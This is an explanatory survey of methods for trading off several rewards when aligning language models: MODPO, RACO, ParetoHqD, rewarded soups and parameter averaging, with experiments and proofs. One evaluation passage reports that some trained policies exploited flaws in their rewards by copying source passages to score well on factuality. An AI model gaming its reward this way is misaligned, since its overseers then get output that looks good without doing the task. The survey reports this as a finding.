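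Loss weighting gives a different Δ for the same two responses. If people compare them on both criteria, 73% choose y₁ for helpfulness and 12% for harmlessness. With equal weights, the combined loss is lowest when the policy predicts the average, 42.5%, which gives a Δ of about −3. The two methods differ more when a gap is large. If y₁ were behind by 10 on harmlessness, the target Δ would be −45 under MODPO but only about −5.5 under loss weighting. Loss weighting gives the smaller target because people already choose the safer response almost every time, so a wider gap can hardly change that percentage.

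### How MODPO performed in 2023

Zhou and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on models with 7 billion parameters. The first used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained policies at six weightings, from all the weight on harmlessness to all of it on helpfulness. The second used QA-Feedback, in which a model answers questions about passages from Wikipedia. They traded people's overall preference against relevance, factuality or completeness, with four weightings for each pair.

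On BeaverTails, they compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF, DPO loss weighting and "DPO soups", which average the parameters of one DPO model per criterion. They also tried generating up to 128 responses and keeping the one with the highest weighted score. To provide a ground truth, they relabelled the data with two published reward models and scored the policies with the same models. MODPO produced a better front than both DPO baselines and one at least as good as multi-objective RLHF's. It tended to do better on helpfulness, while multi-objective RLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning easily leads to refusals, which are safe. With the stronger KL penalty (β = 0.5), MODPO's lead was larger, though its policies also moved a little further from the reference model.

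With the original human labels, MODPO again had the better front, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also did better on QA-Feedback, especially when one of the rewards was relevance or factuality. Each MODPO policy took a little under a third of the GPU time of a multi-objective RLHF policy. MODPO had a large lead in an experiment with three rewards: relevance, factuality and overall preference.

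These results are good evidence that MODPO can replace reinforcement learning at this scale, but the evaluation was fairly weak. No people judged the outputs, and on QA-Feedback the reward models used in training also scored them. Zhou and colleagues tested each policy after every tenth of a pass through the data and plotted only the checkpoints that lay on a front, which hides how much a typical checkpoint varies. Some policies also exploited flaws in the rewards, sometimes just copying passages from the source text when factuality or completeness had most of the weight.

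### Where MODPO runs into trouble

The loss divides by w_k, so it becomes extreme as that weight approaches zero. In the example above, lowering the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.01 changes the margin from −2 to −198. A comparison that y₁ wins then has almost no effect on the policy, while one that y₂ wins pushes the policy fifty times as hard as the previous maximum. If both criteria have comparison datasets, developers can avoid this by training on the dataset for the criterion with the larger weight. Zhou and colleagues swapped the two datasets on BeaverTails and found similar results.

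Errors in the margin models carry over directly into the target. If the harmlessness model estimated the gap at −1 instead of −2, the best Δ would be 0 instead of −5, and the policy would not learn to prefer the safer response. Multi-objective RLHF has the same weakness, since it uses a reward model for every objective. But it has the advantage of scoring the policy's own responses during training, whereas MODPO uses a fixed set of pairs. As a MODPO policy moves away from the reference model, it may produce responses unlike any in the data, and the loss does not directly correct them. A later method, MO-ODPO, generates new pairs during training.

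MODPO also requires one training run for each weighting. Like multi-objective RLHF, it optimizes a linear weighted sum, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation because people's real preferences may not combine linearly.

### Conflicting labels and conflicting gradients

In many preference pairs, one response wins on one criterion and loses on another. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in 53.8% of BeaverTails pairs. In HelpSteer, a dataset about response quality, the share was 11.9% with three criteria and 17.9% with five. The researchers also trained Alpaca-7B on equal-sized subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. The fronts of both MODPO and DPO soups fell as the share of conflicts rose. At 90%, DPO soups did little better than the model before training.

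Li and colleagues explain this by saying that the losses for the two criteria are exact opposites on a conflicting pair, but the losses pull in opposite directions with different strengths, and training settles on a compromise. A simpler explanation is that the model can learn how to improve on both criteria from a pair in which one response is better on both, but can learn only how to trade one for the other from a conflicting pair. This would also explain why the subsets with fewer conflicts produced a narrower range of trade-offs.

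To remedy this, they add better responses to the data. They train one DPO model per criterion and mix the models' predictions to generate new responses, which the models then criticize and rewrite. They keep a new response only if it scores higher than both original responses on every criterion, and train on comparisons between it and the originals. On BeaverTails, this raised the average helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by 3.0.

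Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the data as it is and change the updates. Their method, RACO, starts from DPO loss weighting, which calculates a gradient g_i for each criterion, the direction of parameter change that raises that criterion's loss fastest. Loss weighting then moves the parameters opposite to g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂. When the gradients conflict, this can make one criterion worse even if a slightly different step would improve both.

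RACO adds a correction at each step:

1. It finds a mixture p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ that, when added to g₀, does the most for whichever criterion would gain least. The numbers p₁ and p₂ are non-negative and sum to one.
2. It cuts each p_i down to w_i if it is larger.
3. It rescales the resulting mixture to c times the length of g₀, adds it to g₀ and moves the parameters the opposite way. The constant c lies between 0 and 1.

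The first and third steps come from an older method for training on several tasks, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). The second step is new, and prevents the correction from overriding the chosen weights. In a toy example with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, CAGrad puts 0.69 of its correction on the criterion that is supposed to count for only 0.05. The correction then points partly against g₀, with a cosine of −0.46 between the two. RACO cuts the 0.69 to 0.05, which raises the cosine to 0.98. After 100 steps, the losses were:

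| Method | First criterion (w = 0.05) | Second criterion (w = 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

After one step, RACO had a lower weighted loss than loss weighting (0.39 against 0.42), mainly because its correction makes the step longer. By step 100, loss weighting had the lowest weighted loss, and RACO had protected the less important criterion but done somewhat worse on the other.

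Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO converges, it converges to a point where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Loss weighting targets the same kind of point. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that RACO can reach trade-offs that loss weighting cannot, and any advantage has to come from the path training takes or where it stops. The proof assumes gradients computed on all the data, while the real algorithm uses small batches.

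The path did seem to matter in experiments. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. The criteria were shortness and human judgements of quality, which conflicted in 60% of pairs. At five weightings, they compared RACO with loss weighting and with AMoPO, which also learns from comparisons without reward models. RACO had the best front for both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama's quality measure, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Both measures assess how well a model ranks held-out pairs, not how good its own summaries are. In a second task, separate models scored newly generated summaries for quality and faithfulness, and RACO again did best.

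The results on BeaverTails were less clear. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's responses with those of the two baselines for four starting models. With equal weights, RACO's win rate ranged from 47% to 71% and was below half in three of the eight comparisons. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, its win rate ranged from 53% to 77%. Chen and colleagues also varied c between 0.4 and 0.8 depending on the model, so a developer would probably need to tune it.

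Chen and colleagues do not include MODPO in their experiments. MODPO uses the same margin models for all weightings, and w appears explicitly in its loss, so they are wrong to say that it needs separate reward models for different weightings and does not let users specify weights.

Other methods replace the weights. *MINT* (2026) selects training pairs according to whichever objective is lowest, a form of Chebyshev scalarization, so it aims for one balanced policy rather than a range. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximizes one objective while keeping the others above chosen minimums. Developers could trace a front by varying these minimums. A minimum is easier to interpret than a weight because it describes the outcome directly.

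### Fine-tuning on data near the front

In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) pick a small number of good responses for each weighting and train the model to imitate them. They use neither comparisons nor reinforcement learning.

First, reward models score every prompt and response in a dataset. The program keeps the examples that no other example dominates, then repeats this selection on the rest until it has enough. For each w, it then draws a line through the space of scores. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, the line runs from the ideal point (1, 1) through (w₁, w₂). For w = (0.3, 0.7), a response on this line falls short of the ideal by 0.7 on the first reward for every 0.3 on the second. With two rewards, Chebyshev scalarization favors the same balance of shortfalls. The 100 kept examples closest to the line become the training set for that w.

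A model can easily overfit to 100 examples, so training has a second stage. Three first-stage models, one for each end of the front and one for the middle, generate responses to 10,000 prompts. The program scores and filters these responses in the same way, and each policy trains on the 50 that best match its line.

Gu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B with a dataset of 160,000 conversations, using reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as collapsed if it had fewer than five words or repeated a short phrase more than three times.

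| Method | Weightings | Collapsed responses | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | 5 | 35.4% | 0.378 |
| Rewarded soups | 11 | 31.3% | 0.361 |
| MODPO | 5 | 14.0% | 0.507 |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 7.0% | 0.753 |

The closest competitor, a conditioned policy called Rewards-in-Context, had a hypervolume of 0.633. Part of ParetoHqD's lead over MODPO and multi-objective RLHF may come from having eleven points on its front instead of five. The multi-objective RLHF policies are also a weak baseline. They seem to have been poorly trained, since they collapsed almost twice as often as the original Llama-2 (18.6%).

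In Gu and colleagues' results, the collapses seem to come from the amount and quality of the data. Gu and colleagues instead blame weighted sums, which they think teach a model conflicting patterns. But when they chose the 100 examples by weighted sum, the first-stage models collapsed in 6.7% of responses, compared with 6.1% when they used the lines. Models that imitated the full dataset collapsed in 35.7%. MODPO also uses a weighted sum, and it collapsed less often than the original model.

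The lines seem to help with variety. Weighted sums often selected the same examples for neighbouring values of w, so the resulting policies behaved alike. Gu and colleagues also built a dataset whose front curved inward, and the weighted sums selected nothing from the part that curved inward. But that front consists of individual examples, and the front of policies need not curve inward too, because policies can randomize. The examples also answer different prompts, so a response may be near the front only because its prompt made high scores easy.

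ParetoHqD spends most of its computing time generating the second-stage data, which it does only three times regardless of the number of weightings. Each additional weighting therefore takes only about 1% of the total computing time. Each weighting still needs its own fine-tuned model, and Gu and colleagues list the storage this takes as a limitation.

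## Averaging the parameters of separately trained experts

Every method in the previous section fine-tunes a separate model for each weighting of the rewards, while a rewarded soup needs only one per reward. Rame and colleagues train an expert on each reward, then average the experts' parameters to get models for the trade-offs in between. Neural networks are highly non-linear, so averaging two good models could easily produce a bad one, and the case for the method is mainly experimental.

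### The recipe

1. Start from one model that already follows instructions, and make a copy for each reward.
2. Train each copy with reinforcement learning on its own reward. The runs don't depend on each other, so they can take place at the same time or in different organizations.
3. Choose mixing coefficients λ₁ to λ_N, non-negative and summing to one, and compute

θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N

where θ_i stands for all the parameters of expert i. If some parameter is 0.2 in the first expert and 0.6 in the second, coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25 set it to 0.3. The result is a single model of the usual size, so it answers as fast as either expert. Changing λ takes some arithmetic and no training, so developers can try many values on validation prompts and keep the one that suits a user.

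When the experts are trained with adapters, expert i changes a matrix W by B_iA_i, so the averaged model should change W by the weighted average of these products. Averaging the B and A matrices separately and then multiplying gives a different result that includes terms such as B₁A₂, whose two matrices were not trained together.

Multi-objective RLHF trains a separate policy on each weighted average of the rewards. A soup trains one expert per reward and sets the trade-off afterward, through the weights λ used to average the experts' parameters. With three rewards and weights in steps of 0.1, this takes three training runs instead of 66.

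The name comes from an earlier paper, *Model soups* (2022), in which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged models that shared one objective but differed in settings such as the learning rate. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, 72 times on the ImageNet classification task. The best single model was 80.38% accurate, and the average of all 72 was 79.97% accurate. A "greedy" soup, which adds models one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall, reached 81.03% with five models.

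A model soup is meant to be a single better model, so it offers no range of trade-offs. Rame and colleagues tested this on image captioning by averaging two runs trained on the same reward with different random seeds. The averages covered only a small part of the front. A developer can still combine the two techniques by first averaging several runs for each reward and then mixing across rewards.

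### The original experiments

In 2023, Rame and colleagues ran their language experiments on the open-weight model LLaMA-7B, training adapters with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The tasks were summarizing Reuters news and Reddit posts, answering technical questions from Stack Exchange, writing movie reviews, and acting as a helpful assistant. Each task had two reward models, and the assistant task also had a version with four.

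They first checked for linear mode connectivity, which here means that each soup's expected rewards lie on or above the straight line between those of the experts. Choosing randomly between the two experts already reaches that line on average, so a soup below it would be no use to someone who cares only about average scores. The soups were above the line on all five tasks.

Beating a lottery is a fairly weak test, so they also compared soups with models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards. For the two summarization tasks, they trained a whole front this way and measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better.

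| Task | Rewarded soups | One run per weighting |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soups' area was 8% larger on news and 1% smaller on Reddit, though variation between runs could easily account for the Reddit difference. On the other tasks, the comparison was with a single run that weighted both rewards equally, and the soups' front passed roughly through that run's result. Averaging still worked when training on news lasted twice as long.

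In the experiment with four reward models, an equal average of four experts' parameters did reasonably well on all four rewards. But all four rewards measure adequacy, so there was little conflict between them. Two other weaknesses are that the same reward models were used for training and evaluation, and that the responses were only 16 to 32 tokens long.

Summaries of a news article about vigilante mobs in Malawi get shorter as λ, the coefficient on the factuality expert, rises from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, with only the completeness expert, the summary reports that mobs have been killing suspected vampires and that the UN and the US embassy have declared no-go zones, but it reaches the length limit mid-sentence. At 0.4, it gives a death toll of nine, still mentions the no-go zones and fits within the limit. At 0.8, it is reduced to "Malawi vigilante mobs have arrested suspected vampires, resulting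 in deaths and violence", and at 1 to "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death".

All eleven versions are fluent, apart from a few cut short. The factuality expert seems to have learned partly to say less, which is a safe way to avoid errors. The soups in between may still make errors. In the soups from 0.5 to 0.8, the mobs arrest suspected vampires, while at 0.9 the authorities arrest suspected members of the mobs. The first claim is probably a garbled form of the second.

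Image captioning gave similar results with five automatic metrics, which score a caption by its overlap with human-written captions. For BLEU1 and ROUGE, soups and separate runs had the same area, 0.140, and setting λ equal to w was close to the best choice. When METEOR replaced ROUGE, separate runs did better. An equal average of five experts beat the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, which the starting model had already been trained on.

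For image generation, Rame and colleagues used two reward models of aesthetic quality. The averaged models scored higher than models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards, and giving the second expert a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 even raised the score on the first expert's own reward. They suspect that averaging also smooths out noise from training, as in a model soup. When the rewards conflicted more strongly, training a separate model for each weighting worked better.

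### Why averaging parameters resembles averaging predictions

Fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short way from its starting point, and over short distances a smooth function is nearly linear. Let f(θ) be a model's output for some input, let θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, and let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters at θ_λ. Then

f(θ₁) ≈ f(θ_λ) + λ g·(θ₁ − θ₂)

f(θ₂) ≈ f(θ_λ) − (1 − λ) g·(θ₁ − θ₂)

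Multiplying the first line by 1 − λ and the second by λ, then adding them, cancels the gradient terms and leaves

(1 − λ) f(θ₁) + λ f(θ₂) ≈ f(θ_λ)

So the averaged model gives approximately the average of the experts' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the experts. For example, suppose a network has one parameter θ and outputs e^θ. Experts at −0.1 and 0.1 have an average output of 1.005, and experts at −1 and 1 have an average output of 1.543. In both cases the averaged network has θ = 0 and outputs 1. The error is about a hundred times larger for the second pair, which is ten times farther apart.

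A language model outputs logits, which are scores for each possible next token. A final step exponentiates these scores and turns them into probabilities, so averaging logits multiplies probabilities together, unlike a lottery, which averages them. We can return to the question about medication, treating each whole response as one token.

| Response | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert | 50/50 lottery | Averaged logits |
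|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 80% | 1% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Partial answer | 19% | 19% | 19% | 52% |
| Refusal | 1% | 80% | 40.5% | 24% |

Averaged logits favour the partial answer because neither expert assigns it a very low probability. To the extent that a soup behaves like averaged logits, it should favour compromises within a single response, which a lottery between experts cannot do.

Before rewarded soups, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared combining models' parameters with combining their logits. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive movie reviews and another on negative ones. They then made the original model more positive by adding either a multiple of the difference between the two copies' parameters to its parameters or the same multiple of the difference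 between their logits to its logits. For multiples from 0 to 1, the two methods gave almost the same positivity and fluency.

Averaging the experts' predictions sometimes works better than averaging their parameters, but it requires running every expert on every request. It did better in Rame and colleagues' captioning experiment, but used twice the compute. In Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP experiment, averaging the outputs of greedily selected models gave 81.90% accuracy on ImageNet, against 81.03% for the greedy soup, which averages parameters. The soup did better on images unlike the training data, with 50.75% against 49.44%.

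Distance in parameters is only a rough guide to whether averaging will work. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, once with GRPO and once with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move towards those that score well. Evolution strategies moved the model 94 times as far as GRPO did, in a nearly perpendicular direction, but accuracy changed smoothly along the line between the two final models. Hoy and colleagues explain this by showing that most of the longer movement resembles a random walk in directions that barely affect the tasks. Both models trained on the same tasks, so averaging models trained on conflicting rewards might give a different result.

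### Two checkpoints in place of six runs

The largest recent test of interpolation comes from reinforcement learning for code. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming contest problems, where a solution has to be both correct and fast enough. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test whose input was shorter than a chosen limit, and 0 otherwise. Slow programs often pass when the inputs are short. Each setting took six runs from the same starting model, five with limits of 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 characters and one with no limit.

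They then scored all the models on the full set of tests for 123 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The table gives the failure rates of a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned without tools, averaged over three random seeds.

| Tests used in training | Ran out of time or memory | Wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs under 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| All tests | 8.7% | 49.0% |

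Stricter training roughly halved the first kind of failure but increased the second. Some of the slow programs also had hidden bugs, but the trade-off remained when Zheng and colleagues relabelled those programs as wrong.

Next they averaged the parameters of a model trained with a loose limit and one trained with a strict limit. As λ moved the average from the loose model toward the strict one, the failures shifted smoothly from slow programs to wrong ones, along the same curve that the six runs had traced. The share of problems solved barely changed. The same happened when the model could run Python or work in a terminal, and with a 7-billion-parameter model. Six runs of the 32-billion-parameter model without tools took about 67,600 GPU-hours, so the two needed for interpolation would take about 22,500.

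Coefficients moderately outside the range from 0 to 1 also worked. Extrapolating past the strict model reduced slow programs further than any training run had. At λ = 2, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on 141 problems that both solved. The share of hard problems solved did not drop much for coefficients between about −0.5 and 1.5, but at more extreme values the models increasingly ran out of tokens before producing a valid answer. The smaller model began to fail at less extreme values than the larger one.

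This is strong evidence that interpolation still works on large models after long reinforcement learning runs, even without a KL penalty to hold the models near their starting point. It is weaker evidence about conflicting preferences, because the six rewards are versions of one another. Any program that passes all the tests also passes the short ones, whereas reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict much more. Although the average stayed flat, 47% of the hard problems were solved at some values of λ and not at others.

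### Mixed results on other recent models

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) averaged two adapters for FLUX.2, an image generator with 32 billion parameters. Both adapters were trained with rewards for human preference and faithfulness to the prompt, and one was also trained with safeguards against known ways of exploiting the preference reward. With Gemini as the judge, images from the two adapted models beat the original model's 64.2% and 63.5% of the time, and images from the equal average beat them 66.0% of the time. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run gave 64.4%, so the difference between the rewards seems to have helped. With another preference model the gain was larger, from 58.1% for the better adapter to 62.6% for the average. These figures come from one random seed, and a single equal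 average provides little evidence about the whole Pareto front.

*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) reports well-structured Pareto fronts from merging specialized versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its search for good merging coefficients gave a higher average hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 settings. This result compares search methods, so it does not show how far the merged models are from directly trained ones.

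*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) compares soups with direct training. The table gives weighted sums of normalized rewards, where higher is better. The table also includes the method of Shi and colleagues, which mixes the experts' predictions.

| Task and reward weights | Rewarded soup | Mixed predictions | One run per weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver (0.3, 0.7) | 0.651 | 0.691 | 0.680 |
| Summaries (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.618 | 0.623 | 0.574 |
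| Assistant (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.830 |

Averaging parameters and mixing predictions scored nearly the same on summaries and the assistant task, as expected from the near-linearity argument. But on the assistant task, both scored far below the model trained for that weighting. A much better policy can therefore exist even when averaging parameters closely approximates mixing predictions.

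The Beaver row is less reliable. When all the weight is on one reward, a soup is the expert for that reward. A separate run has the same objective, so the two should score about the same. On Beaver, the soup scored 0.960 and the separate run 0.651, which suggests that the separate runs went badly. On the assistant task, the scores were 0.909 and 0.902, so poor training of the expert probably does not explain the soup's deficit there.

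Other work is more negative. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that when experts differ too much, the merged policy can do poorly on every objective. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) found that merging single-objective experts often caused sharp trade-offs, and that models meant to switch between long reasoning and direct answers sometimes collapsed into one mode. The paper attributes these problems to experts drifting apart, and got better results on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B by training each expert on a data mixture weighted towards its own objective. All of those experts were trained with supervised fine-tuning, so the method still needs testing on experts trained with reinforcement learning.

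Another remedy is to make the model more nearly linear in its parameters. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a linearized version of the model with DPO. If a model is exactly linear in its parameters, averaging the experts' parameters gives the same result as averaging their outputs. Mixing the resulting experts generally gave broad, smooth trade-offs between helpfulness and verbosity, while ordinary DPO on mixed data gave one trade-off per training run.

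## When averaged parameters are Pareto-optimal

Averaging experts did about as well as direct training on some tasks and much worse on others. Rame and colleagues base the method on two assumptions, which they call working hypotheses because their experiments mostly support them but they can prove them only approximately, in a simplified setting. Below, R_k(θ) is the expected value of reward k for the model with parameters θ.

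One assumption is linear mode connectivity, the property that an average never scores below a lottery with the same coefficients. For every reward k and all mixing coefficients λ, it requires

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N)

The other assumption, coverage, is that for every point on the Pareto front, some average of the experts has exactly those expected rewards. If coverage holds, then for every w there is a λ whose average has the highest possible weighted sum of expected rewards, but coverage does not identify that λ.

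Connectivity does not imply coverage. A developer can test connectivity by comparing the averages with lotteries between the experts, but testing coverage would require comparing them with every model that training could reach, including those with parameters far from the line between the experts. If a plot of rewards shows the averages above the straight line joining the experts, that is good evidence for connectivity but weak evidence for coverage.

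### Equal curvature in all directions

A smooth function is nearly quadratic close to its maximum, so Rame and colleagues analyse quadratic rewards. In the simplest case, each reward falls off equally fast in every direction from its own expert:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖²

Here η_i is the curvature of reward i and ‖θ − θ_i‖ is the distance from expert i. Setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives the best model for w:

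θ = (w₁η₁θ₁ + … + w_Nη_Nθ_N) / (w₁η₁ + … + w_Nη_N)

The optimal parameters are a weighted average of the experts' parameters, so averaging covers the Pareto front exactly. But the correct λ_i is proportional to w_i η_i, and it equals w_i only if all the curvatures η_i are the same.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the experts are at 0 and 1, the curvatures are 1 and 4, and the weights are equal. The table gives the loss on each reward, which is how far the model scores below that reward's expert.

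| λ₂ | Loss on reward 1 | Loss on reward 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.400 |

If a user wants equal weights, a developer who sets λ equal to w gets the model in the top row. That model is still Pareto-optimal, but it is the best model for weights of (0.8, 0.2), which suit someone who thinks the first reward matters four times as much as the second.

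Nobody has to measure curvature to correct this. Let Δ₁ be the amount of reward 1 that is lost by going from expert 1 to expert 2, and let Δ₂ be the amount of reward 2 lost by going the other way. With two quadratic rewards, the best coefficient is

λ₂ = w₂Δ₂ / (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

In the example, the gaps are 1 and 4, which gives 0.8 again. The formula comes from a step in the proof by Rame and colleagues and needs only the two experts' scores. It also implies that λ = w is a reasonable choice when the two gaps are about equal.

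### Curvature that differs between parameters

Real rewards are unlikely to fall off equally fast in every direction. Suppose a model has two parameters. Reward 1 has a curvature of 1 in the first parameter and 10 in the second, and reward 2 has a curvature of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. The expert for reward 1 is at (0, 0) and the expert for reward 2 is at (1, 1). A model at (x, y) loses x² + 10y² on reward 1 and 10(1 − x)² + (1 − y)² on reward 2.

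| Policy | Loss on reward 1 | Loss on reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 lottery between the experts | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Average at (0.5, 0.5) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Model at (0.909, 0.091) | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The average loses half as much as the lottery, so it easily passes the connectivity test. But the model in the last row, which is the best one for equal weights, dominates it. Every other average between these experts is also dominated by some model off the line, and the experts are the only Pareto-optimal models on the line.

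Averaging falls short here because it applies the same λ to every parameter. Reward 2 is ten times as sensitive to the first parameter as reward 1, so a good compromise takes the first parameter almost entirely from expert 2 and the second almost entirely from expert 1. Rame and colleagues suggest using an older merging method that gives each parameter its own coefficient, based on an estimate of its curvature. They note that these estimates are hard to compute for networks with billions of parameters.

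If both experts started at (0, 1), then expert 1 changed only the second parameter and expert 2 changed only the first. Averaging keeps half of each change. Adding both changes in full gives (1, 0), which loses just 1 on each reward. So averaging can fail because it halves two changes that barely interfere with each other.

### How much averaging can lose

Rame and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage for two quadratic rewards. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any single parameter, with the larger curvature on top. The weighted sum of the best average falls below the best possible weighted sum by at most

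w₁²w₂²(MΔ₁ − Δ₂)(MΔ₂ − Δ₁) / [(w₁w₂(M − 1)² + M)(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)]

If the weights are equal and both gaps equal Δ, this simplifies to

Δ · (M − 1)² / (4(M + 1)²)

This limit is about 2.8% of the gap when M is 2 and 16.7% when M is 10, and it never exceeds 25%. The two-parameter example reaches the limit. The gaps are 11, and the average's weighted loss is 1.84 above its minimum, which is 16.7% of 11. In the one-parameter example M is 4, but the limit is zero because Δ₂ is exactly four times Δ₁.

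The result assumes that each expert maximizes its reward and that the parameters do not interact (or that one change of coordinates removes the interactions for both rewards). Neither assumption holds for a real language model, so the percentages are only a guide to which factors matter.

In this analysis, the optimality of averaging depends on how much the rewards' curvatures differ, rather than on how much the rewards conflict. If two rewards have identical curvatures, M is 1 and the averages are optimal no matter how far apart the experts are. Rame and colleagues expect averaging to do worse when rewards are opposed, because they expect the curvatures of such rewards to differ more. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring any curvatures.

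The analysis also suggests that a KL penalty helps. Near the reference model, the penalty is roughly quadratic and adds the same curvature to both objectives. Adding 10 to every curvature in the two-parameter example lowers M from 10 to about 1.8 and the limit from 16.7% of the gap to 2.1%.

### A network whose averages miss the optimum

Treating the rewards as quadratic is an approximation, and without it the averages may not include the best policy, even when every expert is perfect. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen with the KL penalty and with most of the related penalties proposed as replacements. For each of these, there is some network, some set of rewards and some w for which no average of the experts is the best policy.

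Their proof for the KL penalty uses three possible responses and three rewards. Each reward gives 1 to its own response and 0 to the other two. The reference model gives every response a probability of one third, and β is 1. The best policies for the three rewards then have logits of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Adding the same number to all three of a policy's logits doesn't change its probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the logits.

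The network has two layers. The first produces three numbers, and the second multiplies them by a 3 by 3 matrix to get the logits. In expert 1, the three numbers are (1, 0, 0), and the matrix has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Experts 2 and 3 have their 1s further along. Averaging the parameters turns the three numbers into (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃) and also puts λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ on the diagonal of the matrix. The logits of the averaged network are therefore

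(λ₁², λ₂², λ₃²)

Now let w be (0, 1/3, 2/3). The best policy has logits of (t, t + 1/3, t + 2/3) for some number t. To match them, the mixing coefficients would have to be the square roots of these logits. Even with t = 0, the square roots are 0, 0.577 and 0.816, which add up to 1.39. Mixing coefficients must add up to 1, so no average gives the best policy.

The squares appear because each expert's change passes through two layers and averaging shrinks it in both. Transformers have many more layers, so the mechanism is not unusual. But the theorem establishes only that such cases exist, and in this one averaging falls only slightly short of the best policy. The reference model scores 0.333 on the training objective (the weighted reward minus the KL penalty), the best average about 0.366 and the best policy 0.370, so averaging achieves nearly nine tenths of the possible improvement.

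For most of the other penalties, the proof uses a simpler network whose parameters are the logits themselves. Averaging parameters then means averaging logits, which is the right way to combine experts under the KL penalty but not under those penalties. With the KL penalty, if the experts differ only in a final linear layer that produces the logits, and the response is a single token, the average with λ = w is exactly the best policy.

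Shi and colleagues also show why some penalty is necessary. Suppose that without one, expert 1 always gives response A and expert 2 always gives response B. Each response scores 1 on its own expert's reward and −1 on the other. Of two other responses, C and D, one scores 0.5 on both rewards and would be the best compromise, while the other scores 0 on both. The experts behave identically whichever of the two is better, so no rule for combining their behaviour can pick the right one in both cases. A KL penalty keeps some probability on every response, and those probabilities reflect how each expert's reward ranks C and D.

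### Equal behaviour, incompatible parameters

Averaging the parameters of two models that behave identically can still produce a bad model. In an attention layer, which controls how much each token draws on the others, the model multiplies the outputs of two parameter matrices called Q and K. Reversing the sign of every number in both matrices leaves the product unchanged. If Q and K were the single numbers 2 and 3, for example, their product would be 6, the same as for −2 and −3. But averaging the original with the reversed version gives 0 and 0, so the layer stops distinguishing between tokens.

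Shi and colleagues compared averaging parameters with mixing predictions on two T5-Large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality. The two methods worked about equally well at first, but averaging did noticeably worse after the researchers reversed the signs of Q and K in the last two layers of the relevance model.

Sign reversal is one of many changes to an attention layer's parameters that leave its function intact. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) identifies all of them, apart from rare special cases. In a basic attention layer, you can multiply Q by an invertible matrix and undo the effect in K, do the same for the layer's other two matrices, and reorder the attention heads. Rotary position encodings, which many recent language models use to keep track of word order, rule out most of the changes to Q and K but still allow sign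 reversal.

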